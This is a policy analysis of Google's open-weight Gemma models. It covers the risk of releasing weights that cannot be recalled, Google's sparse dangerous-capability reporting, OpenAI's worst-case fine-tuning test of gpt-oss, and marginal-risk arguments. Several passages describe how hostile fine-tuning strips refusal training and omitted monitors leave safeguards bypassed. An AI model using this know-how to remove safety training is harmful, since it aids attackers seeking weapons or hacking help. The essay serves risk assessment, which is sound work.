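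In biology, the attacker's advantage is harder to overcome. DNA screening software can be updated almost as easily as any other program, as Microsoft's work shows, but making people immune to a new pathogen means developing, testing and manufacturing a vaccine, then giving it to millions of people while the disease spreads. Stronger defences are therefore a much weaker substitute for keeping dangerous capabilities away from attackers in cases of severe biological misuse, which the 2025 paper also describes as hard to defend against.

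Google assumes that cyber defences will improve when it argues that Security Level 2+ is enough protection for models with dangerous hacking skills. This is much more likely to hold for a large company that can install patches within days than for a small hospital or software maintained by volunteers. Google could test the assumption by publishing how long the flaws its own models find stay unpatched in the systems people use.

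## Gemma: releasing weights that cannot be recalled

Google guards Gemini's weights against theft but publicly releases the weights of its Gemma models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes them as lightweight, open models built from the same technology as Gemini. Anyone can download them, run them on private hardware and modify them.

*Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that Gemma models had passed a billion downloads by August 2026. Developers had also published more than 100,000 modified versions in two years, according to *谷歌开源端侧模型家族 Gemma 总下载量破 10 亿次，派生超 10 万个变体* (IT之家, 2026). One person or program may download a model many times, so there may be fewer than a billion users, but Google could never find and delete all the copies.

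The 2025 paper has no section on releasing weights openly, but Shah and colleagues say that fine-tuning easily removes safeguards and that a developer cannot secure something again after releasing it. Google also warns in its framework that a release may let people remove "any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

### Which safeguards survive a release

Google cannot monitor someone who runs Gemma on their own computer, because their requests never reach Google. Google can publish a monitor alongside the model, as it did with ShieldGemma 2, which labels dangerous, sexual and violent images. This helps honest developers building apps, but an attacker can leave the monitor out.

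Account checks don't work for released weights either. Google could ask for identification before each download, but one approved person could then repost the file for everyone else. Protecting the weights against theft also has no purpose once they are public.

The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but an attacker can undo it with further training. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's own open-weight model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, with no loss of capability on general tests.

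Capability suppression may partly last after a model's weights are released. In the experiments described earlier, models trained on filtered data withstood hostile fine-tuning that would cost about $100 in computing power, far less than a serious attacker could spend. Milder filtering may achieve even less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training its open model, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

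Society's defences still work, because a well-patched hospital server is hard to break into whichever model the attacker uses.

Google also loses the ability to correct its mistakes. It can block a new jailbreak for every Gemini user. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in Gemma, Google can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it.

A control case for an open release would therefore have very little support, so Google has to rely mainly on an inability case. It needs to show that the model could not contribute to severe harm even if an attacker removed its refusals and trained it further.

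### What Google has published about Gemma

Google published more about the dangerous capabilities of Gemma 2 than about those of its stronger successors. The technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) covers both hacking and weapons knowledge. The largest model, with 27 billion weights, did much better than an earlier Gemma coding model on the easier capture-the-flag challenges, but much worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In a separate set of ten challenges, the Gemma 2 model completed none, though it reached 22 of 45 intermediate milestones. Google also gave the Gemma models multiple-choice questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects and rated their knowledge as low.

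For Gemma 3, released in March 2025, Google repeated the CBRN questions because the new models were better at science. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) again describes their CBRN knowledge as low without giving a score. Google published no hacking results.

For Gemma 4, Google published neither. It released the first models in April 2026 and added a version for laptops in June, which Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, announced. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes major improvements in every category of content safety, which covers subjects such as hate speech, harassment and dangerous instructions. It contains no CBRN or hacking score, although the models had become far more capable:

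| Test | Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| Difficult command-line tasks (Terminal Bench Hard) | 4.0% | 36.0% |

If better science results were a reason to test Gemma 3's weapons knowledge, they were a much stronger reason to test Gemma 4's, although a good score on these general tests doesn't make a model dangerous.

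Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, states that Gemma 4 underwent the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini. If these included tests for dangerous capabilities, Google has not published the results. It has been more open about Gemini than about Gemma, whose weights it cannot recall. For example, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the model had not reached the CBRN threshold, but acknowledges that its accurate and detailed technical abilities could lower barriers at several stages of an attack.

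Google tested Gemma 4 without safety filters, which are usually separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. Removing them doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model. The results show how often the released version breaks Google's content rules, but an attacker can change that rate by fine-tuning the model. Neither the Gemma 3 nor the Gemma 4 report describes a test after hostile fine-tuning.

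Wallace and colleagues criticise this practice and cite the first Gemma report as an example. They consider refusal rates useful, but point out that such tests cover only the released version, while a determined attacker would use a modified one.

### Testing Gemini instead of Gemma

Google tested Gemma 3 lightly, following a rule of thumb that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often provides enough assurance about less capable ones. If Gemini can't help with an attack, a much weaker model with similar training probably can't either. The rule saves a lot of work and is reasonable as long as the stronger model is clearly below the thresholds.

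The rule fails when the stronger model may be dangerous. Argon may have reached two CCLs, so its results can't show that a weaker model is safe. Google would have to test the weaker model directly.

The rule also assumes that the weaker model is weaker at everything, but a small model trained on one subject may outperform a larger general model on that subject. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released CellGemma, an open model built on Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs (Razzaq, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*). Nothing suggests that CellGemma is dangerous, but Gemini's test results would be poor evidence of whether it is.

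### Whether the framework covers Gemma

Google's framework requires a critical capability assessment only for new frontier models, which it defines as models with general abilities near or above those of Google's other models.

Gemma 4 probably falls outside this definition. Its largest model scored 19.5% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, slightly below the 21.6% that Google had reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and by April 2026 Google had much stronger models. However, Google doesn't say how near the frontier a model has to be, and the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4*, advertises the larger versions as "frontier intelligence".

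Google says it "may" check whether non-frontier models need the full assessment. The Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports say Google upheld the framework's commitments, but those commitments require very little if Gemma is not a frontier model.

The similar exam scores also give Google a good reason to publish a hacking score for Gemma 4, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold. One academic exam can't show that Gemma 4 is as good at hacking as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the test conditions may have differed.

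The definition will become a bigger problem as models improve, because it is relative while the CCLs are not. Suppose Google releases a Gemma model in 2027 that matches Argon, when the best Gemini model is far ahead. The Gemma model might have reached two CCLs and still not count as a frontier model. Google could fix this by requiring a full assessment before it releases the weights of any model as capable as the first Gemini model that set off an alert.

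If an openly released model reached a misuse threshold, the framework's exception for open releases would cover only the security of the weights. Google would still have to judge that the deployment safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Since an attacker could remove most of those safeguards, Google would probably have to argue that its model added little to what was already available.

### What the licence forbids

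Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the model for any purpose if they keep the required notices. The licence is irrevocable, so Google can't withdraw this permission later. WaveSpeed's *What Is Google Gemma 4?* presents the lack of acceptable-use restrictions as an advantage of the change to Apache 2.0.

A ban on weapons work in the license might have helped Google get a website to take down a version of the model that someone had trained for attacks. Under Apache 2.0, Google would have to rely on the website's own rules or on the law. The ban would not have stopped a criminal from using the model.

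### How OpenAI tested the worst case

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2025 as it prepared to release gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability (roughly OpenAI's equivalent of a CCL) in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also examines whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

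To answer them, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power, but could not build such a model from scratch.

Fine-tuning improved the model substantially in biology. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released version scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on only one of the team's own biology tests, and by one point. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model, with web browsing.

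Fine-tuning made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The released model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. After fine-tuning, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. None of the models succeeded in the simulated networks without hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching for flaws in private, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

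OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned version had not reached High in either area. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The researchers had probably underestimated what attackers could already do with rival models, because they hadn't fine-tuned those models in the same way.

This is much better evidence for an open release than a low rate of policy violations. The rise from 0% to above the experts' score shows how badly a test of the released version can understate what an attacker could get. But OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have drawn out more capability.

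The reassuring result is also specific to a model from 2025. Argon later completed all 12 of Google's simulated attacks, so the same study on a newer model could produce the opposite result. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Whether one more open model matters

When Google released Gemma 3, it argued that the effect on the overall risk would be negligible because larger, powerful open models were already available. This is the marginal-risk argument:

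added risk = risk after the release − risk from the models already public

If an attacker could already download a model that gave a 5% chance of success, a new one that gave 4% would add almost nothing.

The argument seems fairly strong for Gemma 4. In June 2026, at least seven open models ranked above it on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. But Arena's rankings reflect which answers people prefer, so they are only a rough guide to how much a model would help an attacker.

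A model's size also affects who can run it. GLM 5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ranked higher but has 744 billion weights, which would take up about 370 gigabytes at four bits each. The largest Gemma 4 model takes up 19.2 gigabytes in compressed form and can run on a consumer graphics card. An attacker could rent a server to run GLM 5.1, so Gemma might add little ability, but running Gemma on a home computer avoids the records that renting leaves with a cloud company.

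A more serious objection is that many small increases can add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 and the best open model scores 60. If each developer is willing to release a model that beats the best open one by up to 3 points, the seventh release could score 81. No single developer added much risk, but together they made a dangerous model public, and none of them can take it back.

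Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Developers of closed models can also push each other to lower their standards, but they can tighten their safeguards later. A fixed limit on capability therefore matters more for open models.

### Better techniques after the release

If outsiders find a better way to draw out a released model's abilities, Google can retest Gemini and add safeguards, but it cannot do that for copies of Gemma on other people's computers.

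The usual reply is that newer models will overtake the old one anyway. Suppose models become dangerous at a score of 80, and an open model scores 60 at release and gains 1 point a month from better techniques. It would become dangerous after 20 months. But if the top score among new open models rose from 60 by 2 points a month, attackers would have a dangerous model after only 10 months, and the older one would hardly matter.

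This reply is convincing only while developers keep releasing stronger open models. If developers stopped because new models had become too dangerous, attackers could keep improving the ones already released. An inability case for an open release should therefore include a margin for future techniques, even if it seems unnecessary at current rates of progress.

### Research and defence

Open weights have benefits for safety. Outside researchers need them to study how knowledge is stored in a model and how to remove it. One of the earlier unlearning experiments used Gemma 2. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers and keep patient data on site. Independent security researchers who can't join the Fairwind Program can use an open model without the guardrails that might block their work.

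The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, considers this overstated. He argues that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. He also argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly.

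Each seems right about a different kind of defender. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can put a new model to use quickly. A small hospital may not benefit until someone else turns the model into a product, but its attackers can use the model right away. So openness is a better argument for releasing models useful to researchers than for releasing models with strong hacking skills.

### What a threshold at one company achieves

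Google's thresholds bind only Google, so their value depends partly on how soon somebody else releases a similar model.

In July 2026, UK AISI found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months previously. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that open models are much cheaper to run.

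Other estimates are similar. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber ability between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months. In May, Epoch AI had estimated that the gap in general ability had averaged four months since January. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

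The real gap may be somewhat longer. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions. The open models may have scored better on the public questions because some of them were in the training data.

If the UK AISI estimate holds, an open model with Argon's hacking skills could appear between February and May 2027, four to seven months after Google opened Argon to the public. Such a model could appear sooner, because the estimate compares open models with the best closed model from any company, and Argon may not have been the best. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already shown large jumps in cyber capability in April 2026.

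Google's safeguards on Argon therefore probably delay attackers' unrestricted access to such skills by months rather than years. The delay still has some value, because publishing Argon's weights would have given attackers that access immediately. But four months is not much longer than the three months organisations typically take to patch exploited flaws, so defenders would have to use the time well. In biology, where defences take longer to build, a few months would help even less.

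Government rules did little to close this gap in 2026. The White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models but, according to The Next Web, did not cover open ones as of August. Many leading open models come from Chinese companies, which neither Google nor a voluntary US programme can control.

Google controls its own next release. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma 4 roughly matched a Gemini model from about a year earlier. If Gemma kept trailing Gemini by a year, Google could have an open model with Argon's abilities ready in autumn 2027. Other companies may well have released similar models by then, and Google could again argue that its own would add little risk. To check that argument, outsiders would need CBRN and hacking scores for a maliciously fine-tuned Gemma model and for its open rivals.
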